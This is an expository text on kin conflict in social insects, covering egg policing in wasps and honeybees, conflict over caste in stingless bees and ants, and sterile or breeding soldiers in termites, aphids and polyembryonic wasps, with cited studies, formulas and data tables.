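The most likely fault is the assumed fertility of the layers. Wenseleers and Ratnieks report active ovaries in 0.07 per cent of honeybee workers, or about 25 in a hive of 35,000. If q is 25, those workers would together lay as many male eggs as the queen, but they lay only about 7 per cent of them. Lowering their assumed fertility to match reduces the threshold to about 98 per cent, which the measured policing meets. This correction combines rough figures from different colonies, but it makes acquiescence plausible again. It also means that something other than egg removal may be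 keeping the layers' output low.

The broader prediction is that fewer workers should lay eggs where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in the ten species whose relatedness the previous section discussed. They measured the effectiveness of policing by comparing the survival of workers' and queens' eggs, or by comparing workers' share of the male eggs with their share of the adult males. They identified the laying workers by dissection.

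| Species | Who polices | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | Queen and workers | 41% | 32% |
| *Vespula rufa* | Queen and workers | 72% | 9% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | Queen and workers | 87% | 12% |
| Tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* | Queen and workers | 92% | 9% |
| *Dolichovespula media* | Queen | 93% | 6% |
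| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | Queen and workers | 94% | 8% |
| European hornet | Workers | 98% | 3% |
| Honeybee | Workers | 98% | 0.07% |
| German wasp *Vespula germanica* | Workers | 100% | 2% |
| Common wasp *Vespula vulgaris* | Workers | 100% | 1% |

The correlation is very strong (−0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The paper wasp and the honeybee are at the extremes, but the other eight species show the same trend. These dissections put the paper wasp's share of egg layers at 32 per cent, more than twice the earlier estimate of 14 per cent. This is one more reason to distrust the close match between that earlier estimate and the kinship prediction.

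A correlation across ten species does not prove that policing causes the restraint, because species with effective policing also tend to have large colonies, and a queen's scent could reduce laying independently of policing. Removing the queen, which also ends the policing, provides some further evidence that policing matters. Her removal raised the share of workers that laid eggs from 1 to 30 per cent in the common wasp, but left it at about 12 per cent in *Dolichovespula saxonica*, where policing had been less strict. If the queen's scent were the main restraint in every species, removing her should have had more effect in *D. saxonica*.

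### Why large colonies depend on the workers

Workers do all the policing in four of the ten species, and policing is most effective in those four. They include the common wasp, with up to 3,000 workers, and the honeybee, with tens of thousands. A queen cannot watch that many workers or inspect their cells. Queens police mainly in small colonies, such as those of bumblebees and paper wasps.

In a small colony, such as the tree wasp's, the queen can do a lot of policing herself. For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed eight colonies of 37 to 184 workers with infrared cameras, for 16 hours each. They emptied the cells of the comb used for raising males and new queens, then tracked every egg the wasps laid there. Unlike the honeybee experiment, this one used eggs that the colony's own workers had laid naturally.

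The workers laid 237 eggs and the queens 222. Within 16 hours, 91 per cent of the workers' eggs had disappeared, half of them less than 40 minutes after laying, while 96 per cent of the queens' eggs remained. Averaged across the colonies, the queen did 49 per cent of the egg policing and the workers 51 per cent. Both also attacked workers as they laid. Other workers stopped 43 of the workers' 299 attempts to lay, and the queen stopped 19. Workers never stopped a queen from laying.

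A single queen therefore did as much policing as about a hundred workers. In a colony of thousands, the same effort would make little difference. Workers can share the task, and the number available to inspect cells grows with the colony.

Bourke argues that policing and colony size reinforce each other. Less conflict makes a colony more productive, so it can grow. In a larger colony, each worker has less power to dominate the others by force and a smaller chance of replacing the queen, so she has less to gain from trying, which reduces conflict further. Kinship can preserve the queen's position in such a colony even though force cannot, because the workers are on average more closely related to her offspring than to any other worker's. Bourke calls a breeder in this position a "virtual dominant".

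Hammond and Keller found that colony size did not predict the share of males that workers produced, which counts against the idea that larger colonies always have less worker reproduction. The finding is compatible with Bourke's argument about who does the policing, since queens could suppress laying in small colonies as successfully as workers do in large ones.

Biologists disagree about how important policing was in the evolution of complex colonies. Boomsma, whose theory Bourke discusses, thinks the decisive step came earlier, when family groups with one lifelong pair of parents evolved workers that could not mate. In his view, policing only refined existing societies. Bourke replies that the feedback between lower conflict and higher productivity could have kept helping behavior worthwhile over the many generations a permanent worker caste would need to evolve. Neither account has direct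 evidence about those early generations. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also doubt that coercion started insect societies. They argue that parents and siblings would gain from coercion so often that, if it could start societies, there would be more of them.

### Police who breed themselves

Kinship gives tree-wasp workers no obvious reason to police each other. Their queens mostly mate once, so workers, whose average relatedness is 0.68, are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. Policing might make the colony more efficient or shift its effort towards females, but filming suggested that some workers police to favour their own eggs. In five cases, a worker who attacked a laying nestmate had just laid an egg herself.

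In these wasps each larva grows in its own cell, and empty cells are scarce. A worker who destroys an egg frees a cell for one of her own. This benefits her no matter how many times her mother mated, because she is always more closely related to her own son than to a sister's son. Wenseleers and colleagues called the behaviour "corrupt worker policing", comparing it to police who abuse their authority for personal gain.

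There were only five cases, and four came from one colony. The researchers usually could not tell whether an attacking worker laid eggs herself, so some attackers may have gained nothing directly. They also did not show that egg-laying workers ate more eggs than other workers did. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in their later review, cite other species in which policing workers lay eggs, so the tree wasp is probably not an exception.

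Self-interested policing still protects most of the queen's reproduction. Only 10 per cent of adult male tree wasps are workers' sons, although workers lay about half of the male eggs. In the largest colony, workers laid 115 eggs during the filming and the queen laid 7. By the end of the trials, 113 of the workers' eggs had gone and all 7 of the queen's remained. But workers that police and also lay eggs do less of the ordinary work, and competition between them wastes effort. Removing most of the workers' eggs does not recover that labour.

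### How workers evade policing

When policing is strict, a worker who finds a way past it gains a great deal. One way is to get rid of the police, which is most practical in bumblebees, where the queen does much of the policing and workers sometimes kill her. Elsewhere the egg has to escape, and the danger does not last long. In the filmed tree wasps, policing removed 58 per cent of workers' eggs in the first two hours after laying, then 16 per cent of the remaining eggs over the next two hours, and 4 per cent of those still remaining over the two hours after that. Older eggs may be harder to identify, or the eggs that survive may have smelled more like the queen's from the start.

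In rare "anarchist" honeybee colonies, workers lay eggs that regularly survive, producing many sons even though a queen is present. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that these eggs escape policing by chemically mimicking the queen's. Honeybees do not distinguish workers' sons from the queen's after hatching, so those that escape as eggs are not removed later. But because anarchist workers produce sons, which neither work nor lay eggs, the habit can spread to other colonies only through mating.

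Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, can produce daughters without mating, so a worker that evades policing can found a line of workers that do the same. Parasitic Cape workers enter colonies of the neighbouring African subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs that the host workers fail to remove. The eggs accumulate, several to a cell. The daughters also lay eggs and do little work, and the host colony eventually dies.

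The damage began after beekeepers moved Cape bees into northern South Africa in 1990. The parasites, which descend from a single worker, killed managed colonies across the region. Like the cheater lineage in the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, they survive by moving on before the host colony dies. Kinship does not restrain them, because they come from outside the host's family but are almost identical to each other. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) compares them to transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours that spread between Tasmanian devils. In both cases, the invader is similar enough to its host to get past defences that would stop a more distant relative.

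Dwarf honeybee workers that lay in other bees' queenless colonies avoid policing, because it has stopped there. The intruders' eggs are checked no more closely than the residents' eggs, and the dying colony uses part of its remaining food and labour to raise the intruders' sons. Workers of another Asian honeybee, *Apis cerana*, also lay in other bees' queenless colonies.

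## Who is allowed to become a queen

In most species, a worker who lays eggs can have only sons, and her nestmates may well eat the eggs. A queen can also have daughters, often thousands of them, so a female gains far more by becoming a queen than by laying eggs as a worker. In many social insects, any young female larva can become a queen or a worker. The larva usually does better as a queen, but the colony needs few queens and many workers. Bourke and Ratnieks (1999), in *Kin conflict over caste determination in social Hymenoptera*, argued that a colony can regulate its castes for the common good only if this conflict is absent or if the larvae have lost control over which caste they become.

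### How many larvae would become queens

If each larva controlled her own caste and the adults could not intervene, some larvae would still become workers, because a colony of only queens would have nobody to feed it. *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera* (Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen, 2003) analyses this scenario for species such as honeybees and stingless bees, in which a new colony starts with one queen and a swarm of workers.

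The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for egg-laying workers. Let q larvae in a colony become queens and w become workers. The young queens compete for a limited number of swarms, so one more queen gets about 1/q of the places, and in each of them she replaces an average sister. She is related to herself by 1 and to the females the colony raises by r_f, so her gain is

(1/q) × (1 − r_f)

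The colony also has one worker fewer out of w. It produces about 1/w fewer swarms, which her sisters would have headed, and 1/w fewer males, to whom she is related by r_m. Her loss is

(1/w) × (r_f + r_m)

Setting the two equal gives the share of females that should become queens:

q/(q + w) = (1 − r_f)/(1 + r_m)

If the mother mated once and lays all the male eggs, r_f is 0.75 and r_m is 0.25, so the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. If she mated with ten males, as in the honeybee, r_f falls to 0.3 and the share rises to 0.7/1.25, or 56 per cent. Such a hive would raise more queens than workers, although it needs only enough queens for a few swarms a year.

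A female larva's incentive to become a queen is slightly stronger in species whose young queens fly off and found nests alone, because a new queen doesn't take a sister's place in a swarm. Weyna, Romiguier and Mullon (2021) modelled such a species in *Hybridization enables the fixation of selfish queen genotypes in eusocial colonies*. In their model, two-thirds of female larvae should become queens when a colony has very many fathers. The formula for swarming species gives 60 per cent for a colony with as many fathers.

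### Control by feeding

According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, only about 0.01 per cent of female honeybees become queens. Adult workers keep the number down by raising most females in small cells and giving them too little food to grow into queens, which are larger. The few larvae that are to become queens get special cells and a diet of royal jelly, a rich secretion from the workers' glands.

The underfed larvae can become queens. When a queen dies suddenly, workers raise new ones by picking several very young larvae out of the hundreds or thousands in worker cells and feeding them royal jelly (Withrow and Tarpy, 2018, *Cryptic “royal” subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies*).

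Adult workers' reason for limiting the number of queens is simpler than their reason for eating other workers' eggs, because it doesn't depend on how many males the mother mated with. Each surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker, and adult workers gain nothing in return because they can no longer become queens. They might prefer a full sister to a half-sister as the next queen, but they seem unable to act on that preference.

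### Bees that cannot control their larvae

*Melipona* stingless bees, mentioned earlier for their surplus queens, also start colonies by swarming, but their queens are no larger than their workers and grow up in the same kind of cell on the same food. The workers seal each cell once the queen has laid an egg in it, so no bee can change the larva's diet afterwards. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, which is close to the share predicted for a colony with one father.

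The formula also predicts that the share of queens will differ between *Melipona* species. In some species, workers lay many of the male eggs, and a female larva is more closely related to a sister's son than to a brother. If workers produce all the males, r_m rises to 0.75 (on the life-for-life scale used earlier) and the predicted share of queens falls from 20 to 14 per cent. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) tested this prediction with data from 12 earlier studies of four species.

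| Species | Males that are workers' sons | Females that become queens |
|---|---|---|
| *Melipona beecheii* | None | 15.8% |
| *Melipona quadrifasciata* and *Melipona subnitida* | 36–51% | 8.6% and 7.1% |
| *Melipona favosa* | Nearly all | 5.1% |

The species fall in the predicted order, but four species would do so by chance one time in 24. The levels fit less well. *M. favosa* produces only about a third as many queens as the formula predicts. Wenseleers and Ratnieks point out that the formula assumes a colony's output falls in proportion to the number of workers it loses, and that a different relationship between the two would bring the figures closer. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* derives the loss of output from a model in which a colony grows until it has enough workers to split in two. An early shortage of workers slows the colony's later growth, so surplus queens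 could reduce its output more than the simple formula allows.

Larvae may not fully control whether they become queens. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* discusses a suggestion that adult *M. beecheii* add geraniol, a scented compound, to newly stocked cells, which makes the larvae develop into queens. This could benefit the adults if many of the surplus queens left and took over unrelated colonies nearby, as queens of a related species do. Virgin *Melipona* queens do enter queenless nests where beekeepers keep colonies together, but *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)* leaves open whether they do so in native forest. Exporting queens might explain part of the surplus in some species, but unlike the conflict theory, it does not obviously explain why colonies raise fewer queens when workers have more sons.

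### Prevention and removal

Honeybee workers prevent surplus queens by withholding the food a larva needs to become a queen. *Melipona* workers kill surplus queens soon after they emerge as adults. Both methods leave the colony with about as many breeding queens as it can use, but killing them wastes far more resources because the colony has already raised them.

An underfed honeybee larva becomes a useful worker, so the colony loses nothing by keeping her from becoming a queen. The workers don't need to identify which larvae would have become queens, because they underfeed nearly all of them. A *Melipona* colony, however, has already used a cell and a full ration of food on each surplus queen before workers can kill her, and it never gets the worker she would have been. *M. beecheii* colonies lose about one potential worker in six this way.

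Killing surplus queens also does little to discourage larvae from developing into queens. *Melipona* workers kill young queens in large numbers, but some young queen must eventually head each new colony. If the workers kill 99 out of every 100, each queen is less likely to survive, but so are her rivals. Her chance of heading a colony therefore stays the same, and so does the advantage of being a queen. Egg policing deters workers from laying because the police mostly spare the queen's eggs, whereas *Melipona* colonies have no approved group of young queens to spare.

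Earlier removal would use fewer resources, but the sealed cells make it difficult. *Single locus complementary sex determination in Hymenoptera* describes the same problem with diploid males, which develop from fertilised eggs through a genetic accident and are usually useless as breeders. Honeybee larvae lie in open cells, and workers eat the diploid males almost as soon as they hatch. *Melipona* workers cannot detect them, so the males grow up normally. In *M. quadrifasciata*, the workers instead kill the queen that produces them and raise a replacement.

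Prevention also has a drawback, since it leaves a honeybee colony with few queens in reserve. If its queen dies unexpectedly, the colony must raise another from a larva that is still young enough, or die out. *Melipona* colonies have unmated queens at almost any time of year. Their workers sometimes shut a few in cells of wax and resin, or in empty storage pots, and these can replace a queen that dies. Overproduction therefore has a benefit, though a colony could get it with far fewer queens than *Melipona* raises.

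### Dwarf queens

Limiting food works only if a small larva cannot become a queen, and in the Brazilian stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata* some small larvae do. Workers build a few large cells for queens and many small ones for workers and males, but a female in a small cell occasionally develops into a dwarf queen the size of a worker.

For *Working-class royalty* (2005), Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues opened 90 combs from 19 colonies and examined 11,574 female pupae. They found 11 normal queens, all in queen cells, and 68 dwarf queens, all in worker cells. The dwarfs were 0.6 per cent of the females in worker cells but 86 per cent of all the queens.

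The dwarf queens had an average dry weight of 5.4 milligrams, compared with 5.1 for workers and 14.3 for normal queens, so they were not the result of accidental overfeeding. They were scattered at random across the comb, which makes it unlikely that the workers had set aside special cells for them. They could also breed, and in a larger sample they headed 12 of 54 colonies, or 22 per cent.

Still, 22 per cent is far below 86 per cent. From these figures, Wenseleers and colleagues calculated in their work on acquiescence that a dwarf queen survives to head a colony only 4.6 per cent as often as a normal one. Workers often keep the large young queens in prison cells for later use and kill the dwarfs. Unlike the killing in *Melipona*, this killing falls mainly on the females that defected, so it can make defection less attractive.

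They regarded the low number of dwarf queens as the expected response to this killing and to the dwarfs' lower fertility. The killing alone is not enough, however. In their model, a larva in a worker cell should become a queen if

(S/q) × (1 − r_f) > (1/n) × (r_f + r_m)

where S is the survival of dwarf queens relative to normal ones, q is now the number of queen cells and n is the number of worker cells. *S. quadripunctata* has roughly a thousand females in worker cells for every one in a queen cell, and its queens mate once and lay the male eggs. With these values, becoming a dwarf queen stops paying only when S falls below 0.4 per cent. At the actual 4.6 per cent, the model predicts that about 18 per cent of the larvae in worker cells should become queens, thirty times as many as do.

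Fertility probably accounts for most of the difference, and this version of the model leaves it out. A larva is related to her own offspring by 0.5 and to a full sister's by 0.375. If she would produce less than 75 per cent as many young as a normal queen, she does better by leaving the breeding to her sister. The fresh weights of the breeding queens imply that a dwarf's ovaries weigh about two-thirds as much as a normal queen's. If egg production is proportional to ovary weight, dwarf queens are below the threshold, and it is unclear why any larvae become one. Perhaps a colony of a few thousand workers doesn't need all the eggs that a large queen can lay.

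Dwarf queens are uncommon in other bees. *Miniature queens in stingless bees* (Ribeiro, 2006) lists records from nine stingless bee species, although nobody had searched for them systematically. In honeybees, larvae in worker cells never become small queens. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that such a queen could not lay enough eggs to sustain a colony of 35,000, and that workers could kill her as a larva because her cell is open.

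### Royal cheats

Leaf-cutting ant workers face a different problem in using food to control which larvae become queens, because larvae with different fathers respond differently to the same conditions. Queens of *Acromyrmex echinatior* mate with several males, so their daughters form father lines, each a group of full sisters. In *Genetic royal cheats in leaf-cutting ant societies*, Hughes and Boomsma (2008) used genetic markers to identify the fathers of queens and workers in five colonies. In about a fifth of the father lines, daughters became queens more often than expected. Daughters in some of these lines seemed generally prone to grow large, while those in others seemed to differ in the switch that determines whether a larva develops into a queen or a worker.

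A male's line could also produce more than its share of queens without his genes affecting caste, if the queen used his sperm mainly when the colony was raising queens and another male's when it was raising workers. *Sperm mixing in the polyandrous leaf-cutting ant Acromyrmex echinatior* makes this unlikely. In 15 colonies with an average of six fathers each, the fathers' shares of the offspring did not change over time.

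How the genes act remains largely unknown. In *Genotypes and phenotypes in a Wolbachia-ant symbiosis*, Frost, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tested whether lines differed in their tendency to produce queens because some resisted *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells. They found no link between infection density and this tendency, but they had too few lines to rule one out.

The royal lines were rare, both within each colony and in the population. Hughes and Boomsma think this rarity protects them, because nestmates can suppress a common cheat more effectively than a rare one. In the announcement *Royal corruption is rife in the ant world* (2008), Hughes said that other ants might notice and act if too many queens came from a single line.

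Suppose the daughters of a royal line are three times as likely as other larvae to become queens. If the line makes up 2 per cent of the female larvae, it produces about 6 per cent of the queens. The colony loses very little labour, and a worker tending the brood seldom meets one of these larvae. If the line makes up half of the larvae, it produces 75 per cent of the queens. Workers meet its larvae constantly, and workers that can recognise and underfeed them save the colony a good deal of labour. Natural selection will favour this ability where royal lines are common, but hardly at all where most colonies contain none.

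This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hughes and Boomsma inferred the suppression from the rarity of royal lines and did not observe workers suppressing a common one. The lines might instead be rare because their genes do harm in some other way. Queens from the more strongly biased lines are no smaller than others, but their bodies are less symmetrical, which may indicate less stable development.

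Honeybees give another reason for caution. Withrow and Tarpy removed the queen from parts of six colonies, let the workers raise emergency queens, and compared the fathers of 512 of these queens with those of 552 workers. On average, 40 per cent of a colony's queens had fathers not found among its sampled workers. These fathers may still have had some worker daughters, because with about 92 workers sampled per colony, a father of 1 per cent of the workers would be missed two times in five.

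Here the workers choose the larvae, so escaping the workers' attention does not explain why the royal lines are rare. Their larvae may be better at attracting that attention, perhaps by smell. Withrow and Tarpy suggest that the lines stay rare because only a minority of new queens are raised in emergencies. When a colony prepares to swarm, the old queen lays eggs directly in queen cells, so workers have little opportunity to favour one line. The lines might also stay rare because royal genes make poorer males or workers.

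A royal line can become common if the colony has another source of workers. In some ants, queens also mate with males of another species or lineage, and the hybrid daughters almost always become workers. The other daughters can then become queens with less harm to the colony. In the model by Weyna and colleagues, if hybrids work as well as ordinary workers and queens have many mates, all the non-hybrid daughters evolve to become queens once a third of the mates are foreign. Queens then benefit from mating with more foreign males, whose daughters replace the missing workers. If hybrids do at least half as much work as ordinary workers, this arms race ends with no ordinary workers and two-thirds of matings outside the species. That point is harder to reach when queens have few mates, because the larvae are then more closely related and gain less from competing with one another.

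## Soldiers and other sterile members

Some young insects become soldiers instead of queens or ordinary workers. A termite soldier has very long jaws, a head gland that discharges defensive chemicals, or both, while its nestmates have much weaker weapons. Yet soldiers rarely turn on their own colony. Most of them cannot breed, many cannot feed themselves, and a colony's existing soldiers inhibit the development of new ones. These features make a revolt less rewarding or less dangerous, but they may have evolved for other reasons.

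### Weapons without offspring

A worker of the termite *Reticulitermes flavipes* can moult and remain a worker, become a replacement breeder, or turn into a soldier after an intermediate presoldier stage. A soldier never moults again (Tarver, Zhou and Scharf, 2010, *Socio-environmental and endocrine influences on developmental and caste-regulatory gene expression*), so it cannot become a breeder. In the ant genus *Pheidole*, the soldiers and the smaller "minor workers" are all sterile because they have no ovaries.

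A sterile soldier can still turn her weapons on her own colony, but she has much less to gain from it. A honeybee worker who got rid of the queen could lay eggs of her own, whereas a *Pheidole* soldier who killed the queen would still have no sons and would lose all the siblings the queen had yet to produce. A sterile soldier also loses less by taking risks for the colony, because she has no offspring to give up. She should risk her life whenever this does more for her relatives than her continued service would.

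Policing can stop when a colony loses its queen, but sterile workers still cannot reproduce. More than a third of honeybee workers lay eggs in queenless colonies, whereas *Pheidole* workers can never lay eggs. The drawback is that a queenless *Pheidole* colony cannot raise a last batch of males from its workers' eggs.

In *Pheidole*, both the soldiers and the unarmed minor workers lack ovaries, so sterility is unlikely to have evolved to make armed members safe. Acquiescence is a better explanation. Once policing or kinship has removed the net benefit of laying eggs, ovaries waste food, and natural selection can eliminate them from armed and unarmed workers alike. Termite soldiers may instead be sterile because growing enormous jaws leaves less material for ovaries or testes. The best evidence for this comes from the few termite soldiers that do breed.

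### Termite soldiers that breed

In some primitive termites, a male occasionally develops both a soldier's jaws and working testes. In *Reproductive Soldier Development Is Controlled by Direct Physical Interactions*, Masuoka, Nuibe and colleagues (2021) describe how they produced these males in the damp-wood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis*. They founded colonies in small dishes, each with one king and one queen. After the first soldier appeared, they removed either the king alone or the king and all the soldiers. Three months later, they counted the colonies in which a breeding soldier had developed.

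| Removed from the colony | When the first soldier appeared | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| King only | 1 of 21 colonies | 5 of 15 | 9 of 47 |
| King and soldiers | 2 of 63 | 4 of 16 | 24 of 47 |

None of the 14 untreated colonies produced a breeding soldier. In the colonies treated after two months, removing the soldiers as well as the king raised the share that produced one from 19 to 51 per cent, so ordinary soldiers also seem to hold back breeding ones. The colonies treated after one month showed no such effect, but they were few.

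The restraint depends on touch. When Masuoka and colleagues put the king and a soldier behind wire mesh in the dish, 8 of 19 colonies still produced a breeding soldier, so an airborne scent is not enough to prevent it. Contact with the queen has the opposite effect. With the king and soldiers gone, breeding soldiers developed in 5 of 12 colonies where the male workers could touch her, and in none of the 10 where mesh kept them apart.

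These males look more like heirs to the king than defectors. They developed from workers, not from sterile soldiers that had recovered their fertility, and they appeared only in colonies where the king was missing or out of reach. Masuoka and colleagues filmed four of them, each with a queen, and three mated. Two of the queens then laid eggs that hatched, although the old king may have been the father. Earlier researchers had suggested that breeding soldiers are an adaptation to fights between young colonies, where an heir with weapons would presumably have an advantage.

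The males' bodies fit the idea that weapons and fertility compete for resources. Their jaws were shorter than ordinary soldiers' jaws but longer than workers', and their testes were the largest of any males measured. The difference between the sexes also fits this idea. When the team removed the queen and the soldiers, a female breeding soldier developed in only 1 of 29 colonies, while ordinary female replacements developed in 27. Masuoka and colleagues suggest that a female needs large ovaries to breed successfully, whereas a male may manage with small testes. In a related termite, *Hodotermopsis sjostedti*, even ordinary soldiers have testes that can make sperm.

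Soldier sterility in termites may therefore have begun as a side effect of growing weapons. But comparing body parts can't determine whether it did, and sterility could have spread further because it also reduced conflict.

### Food from the workers

Termite soldiers cannot feed themselves, so workers feed them. A soldier that deserted the colony, or that killed or drove off its workers, would starve.

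Dependence on the colony is a weaker restraint than it appears, because an insect can depend on a colony and still exploit it. Cheaters in the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* cannot raise young without the workers around them, but they still cheat. Dependence gives a soldier a reason to keep the workers alive but no reason to fight for them, and it does not stop the soldier from taking more than its share.

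Watanabe, Gotoh and colleagues (2014), in *Social interactions affecting caste development through physiological actions in termites*, treat feeding soldiers only as a burden on the colony. This is the simplest reading, because jaws specialised for fighting are probably bad at eating wood. There would be better evidence that dependence evolved as a means of control if soldiers had lost the ability to feed themselves even though their jaws still allowed it.

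Watanabe and colleagues report that in groups of the termite *Coptotermes formosanus* with too many soldiers, the other members died at a high rate, presumably because too few workers remained to look after everyone.

### A limit on the number of soldiers

Soldiers are a small minority in termite colonies. Watanabe and colleagues cite the entomologist Michael Haverty, who surveyed 112 species and found a low proportion of soldiers in every one. In *R. flavipes*, soldiers make up about 2 per cent of the colony on average over a year.

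Soldiers help keep their own numbers down. Young colonies of *Zootermopsis angusticollis* usually have a single soldier for a long time. If an experimenter adds a soldier before the colony has produced its own, the colony does not produce one. If the experimenter removes the soldier, another worker starts to develop into a replacement.

Tarver and colleagues tested the effect in *R. flavipes*. They set up five dishes of 100 workers and five of 90 workers with 10 soldiers. After 30 days, presoldiers had appeared only in the dishes that started without soldiers. The termites came from only one colony. The dishes with soldiers also had 10 per cent fewer workers, but that difference is unlikely to explain a complete absence of presoldiers.

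The chemistry behind this is less clear. A worker turns into a soldier when its level of juvenile hormone, which regulates insect development, rises high enough. Tarver and colleagues kept groups of 15 workers on paper treated with the hormone, and some became presoldiers. Live soldiers inhibit the development of new ones, but adding an extract of soldier heads to the hormone increased the number of presoldiers, as it had in earlier work. In one colony, the share of workers that became presoldiers rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The extract had no visible effect without the hormone.

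Later work suggests an answer to the puzzle. According to Watanabe and colleagues, one of the extract's two main ingredients, γ-cadinenal, inhibits the development of soldiers, while the other, γ-cadinene, promotes it. A crude extract could therefore have either effect, depending on the mixture. But chemists have failed to detect these substances in some populations of the species, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Live soldiers may also reduce the supply of juvenile hormone, since a gene that probably helps to make it was less active in workers after five days with soldiers. The inhibition by live soldiers is better established than its mechanism.

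*Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes a similar but separately evolved system in *Pheidole* ants. Adult soldiers give off a pheromone that makes larvae less likely to become soldiers. If a colony has too many soldiers, there is more pheromone and most larvae become minor workers. If many soldiers die, there is less pheromone and more larvae become soldiers. Without any ant keeping count, the colony returns to its usual ratio of soldiers to minor workers over a few generations of workers.

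Several facts suggest that the number of soldiers stays low and stable for reasons other than the risk of a revolt, although a low, stable number would limit the damage that soldiers could do in one.

The king and queen have the most to lose from a revolt, yet in at least four termite species, workers develop into soldiers more often when the royal pair is present. In one of these species, *Z. nevadensis*, the additional soldiers are sterile, and contact with the king prevents the development of soldiers that can breed. This suggests that weapons alone don't make a soldier a threat to the royal pair.

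The number of soldiers also varies in ways that suit defence. In *R. flavipes*, it rises with temperature and peaks just before the colony produces its most valuable young, the winged breeders.

*Tradeoffs in the Evolution of Caste and Body Size* (McGlynn, Diamond and Dunn, 2012) compared 26 *Pheidole* species and found that soldiers made up from 2 to 27 per cent of the workers, depending on the species. At the upper end there are fewer than three minor workers for each soldier, and these colonies function well. Smaller species had relatively more soldiers, and the size of the minor workers alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the proportion of soldiers. A larva becomes a soldier if it grows past a certain size, and McGlynn and colleagues think that species with more soldiers have evolved a lower threshold. Since *Pheidole* soldiers have no ovaries, a colony with many of them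 is in little more danger of revolt than a colony with few.

The trade-off between feeding soldiers and defending the colony is therefore the more convincing explanation, though it is still mostly an inference. Watanabe and colleagues note that only a few studies have examined why particular caste ratios benefit a termite colony, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether the risk of internal conflict plays any part.

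### Aphids in a stranger's gall

Some aphids also have soldiers, and they show what can happen when soldiers keep the ability to breed. These aphids live in galls, hollow growths they cause on plants. In the poplar aphid *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, one female founds each gall and produces all its inhabitants without mating, so they are clones. Between a quarter and a half of them are soldiers, which attack predators and clear out waste.

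An aphid soldier is a juvenile that delays growing up. In *P. spyrothecae*, it stays in its first stage about three times as long as other young aphids, and most soldiers probably die before they can breed. But a soldier that moults can become an adult and breed. In its own clone's colony, it gains little by maturing sooner, because its clone-mates' offspring carry the same genes as its own would.

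This changes if the soldier walks into another clone's gall. Two aphids in a gall have a relatedness of 1 if they belong to the same clone and near zero if they don't. If the intruder's clone makes up 5 per cent of the gall's aphids, 19 of every 20 aphids it saves by fighting a predator belong to other clones, so it would do better to leave the fighting to the residents and start breeding.

Intruders in a related species, *Pemphigus obesinymphae*, do this. Abbot, Withgott and Moran reported in 2001 that they stop defending and develop faster when they are in another clone's gall. On average, 41 per cent of the aphids in a gall did not belong to the founder's clone, but this figure comes from only seven galls, as Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues point out in their summary of the work in *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae* (2002).

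Their own results for *P. spyrothecae* suggest that such heavy mixing is not typical. They put sticky traps around galls in England and caught very few migrating aphids, about one arriving at each gall every six weeks. Apart from winged adults leaving to start the next stage of the life cycle, every migrant was a soldier. They also collected galls, mostly in Italy, and used genetic markers to identify outsiders. Among 277 aphids from 13 galls, an average of 10.4 per cent were outsiders, ranging from none to 59 per cent. In one further gall, 12 of the 527 aphids they tested were outsiders, from nine clones.

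Some of the outsiders were past the soldier stage or belonged to forms that never serve as soldiers. Since only soldiers seem to migrate between galls, these aphids must have grown up in the foreign gall or been born there to migrants. Johnson and colleagues did not observe the migrants' behaviour, so it is unclear whether the migrants shirked defence as those of *P. obesinymphae* do. The researchers think the usual level of mixing is too low to stop soldiers from evolving.

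Movement between galls is nevertheless widespread in these aphids, and Abbot (2009), in *On the Evolution of Dispersal and Altruism in Aphids*, infers that the conditions for it existed before soldiers evolved. Aphids have no known way of recognising and excluding outsiders. Most soldiers keep defending their gall because they are usually surrounded by their own clone. The bumblebee workers that developed their ovaries in strangers' nests responded to a similar change, and both they and the aphids had kept the ability to breed. A fully sterile soldier in a foreign colony might stop defending it, but she could not breed there.

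### Wasp larvae that kill their brothers

A sterile insect can still pass on its genes through relatives, and it may be more closely related to some of them than to others. The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* is an extreme example. The female usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth's egg. As the caterpillar grows, each wasp egg divides into 1,000 to 2,000 genetically identical embryos. Most become larvae that eat the caterpillar and emerge as adult wasps. Some become soldiers, which have large jaws, never mature and die inside the caterpillar. The female soldiers kill most of their brothers.

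Relatedness explains why female soldiers kill their brothers. A female soldier has a relatedness of 1 to her sisters in the brood, because they are her clones, and 0.25 to her brothers. She has no offspring, so killing a brother helps her pass on her genes if the food he would have eaten supports more than a quarter of an extra sister. The two sexes are about the same size, so each brother's death makes room for roughly one sister, a net gain of about 0.75.

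By the same reasoning, male soldiers should kill sisters. A male's relatedness is 1 to his clone brothers and 0.5 to his sisters, so he would gain 0.5 each time a brother replaced a sister. But the adults mate as soon as they emerge, and a few males can fertilise many females. An extra brother therefore adds little to a brood that already has enough males, whereas an extra sister can lay eggs of her own.

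Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007) modeled this conflict in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*. Andy Gardner described it to The New York Times (2007) as "a war between the two sexes." If soldiers evolved because of this conflict, female eggs should produce more soldiers than male eggs do, and they appear to.

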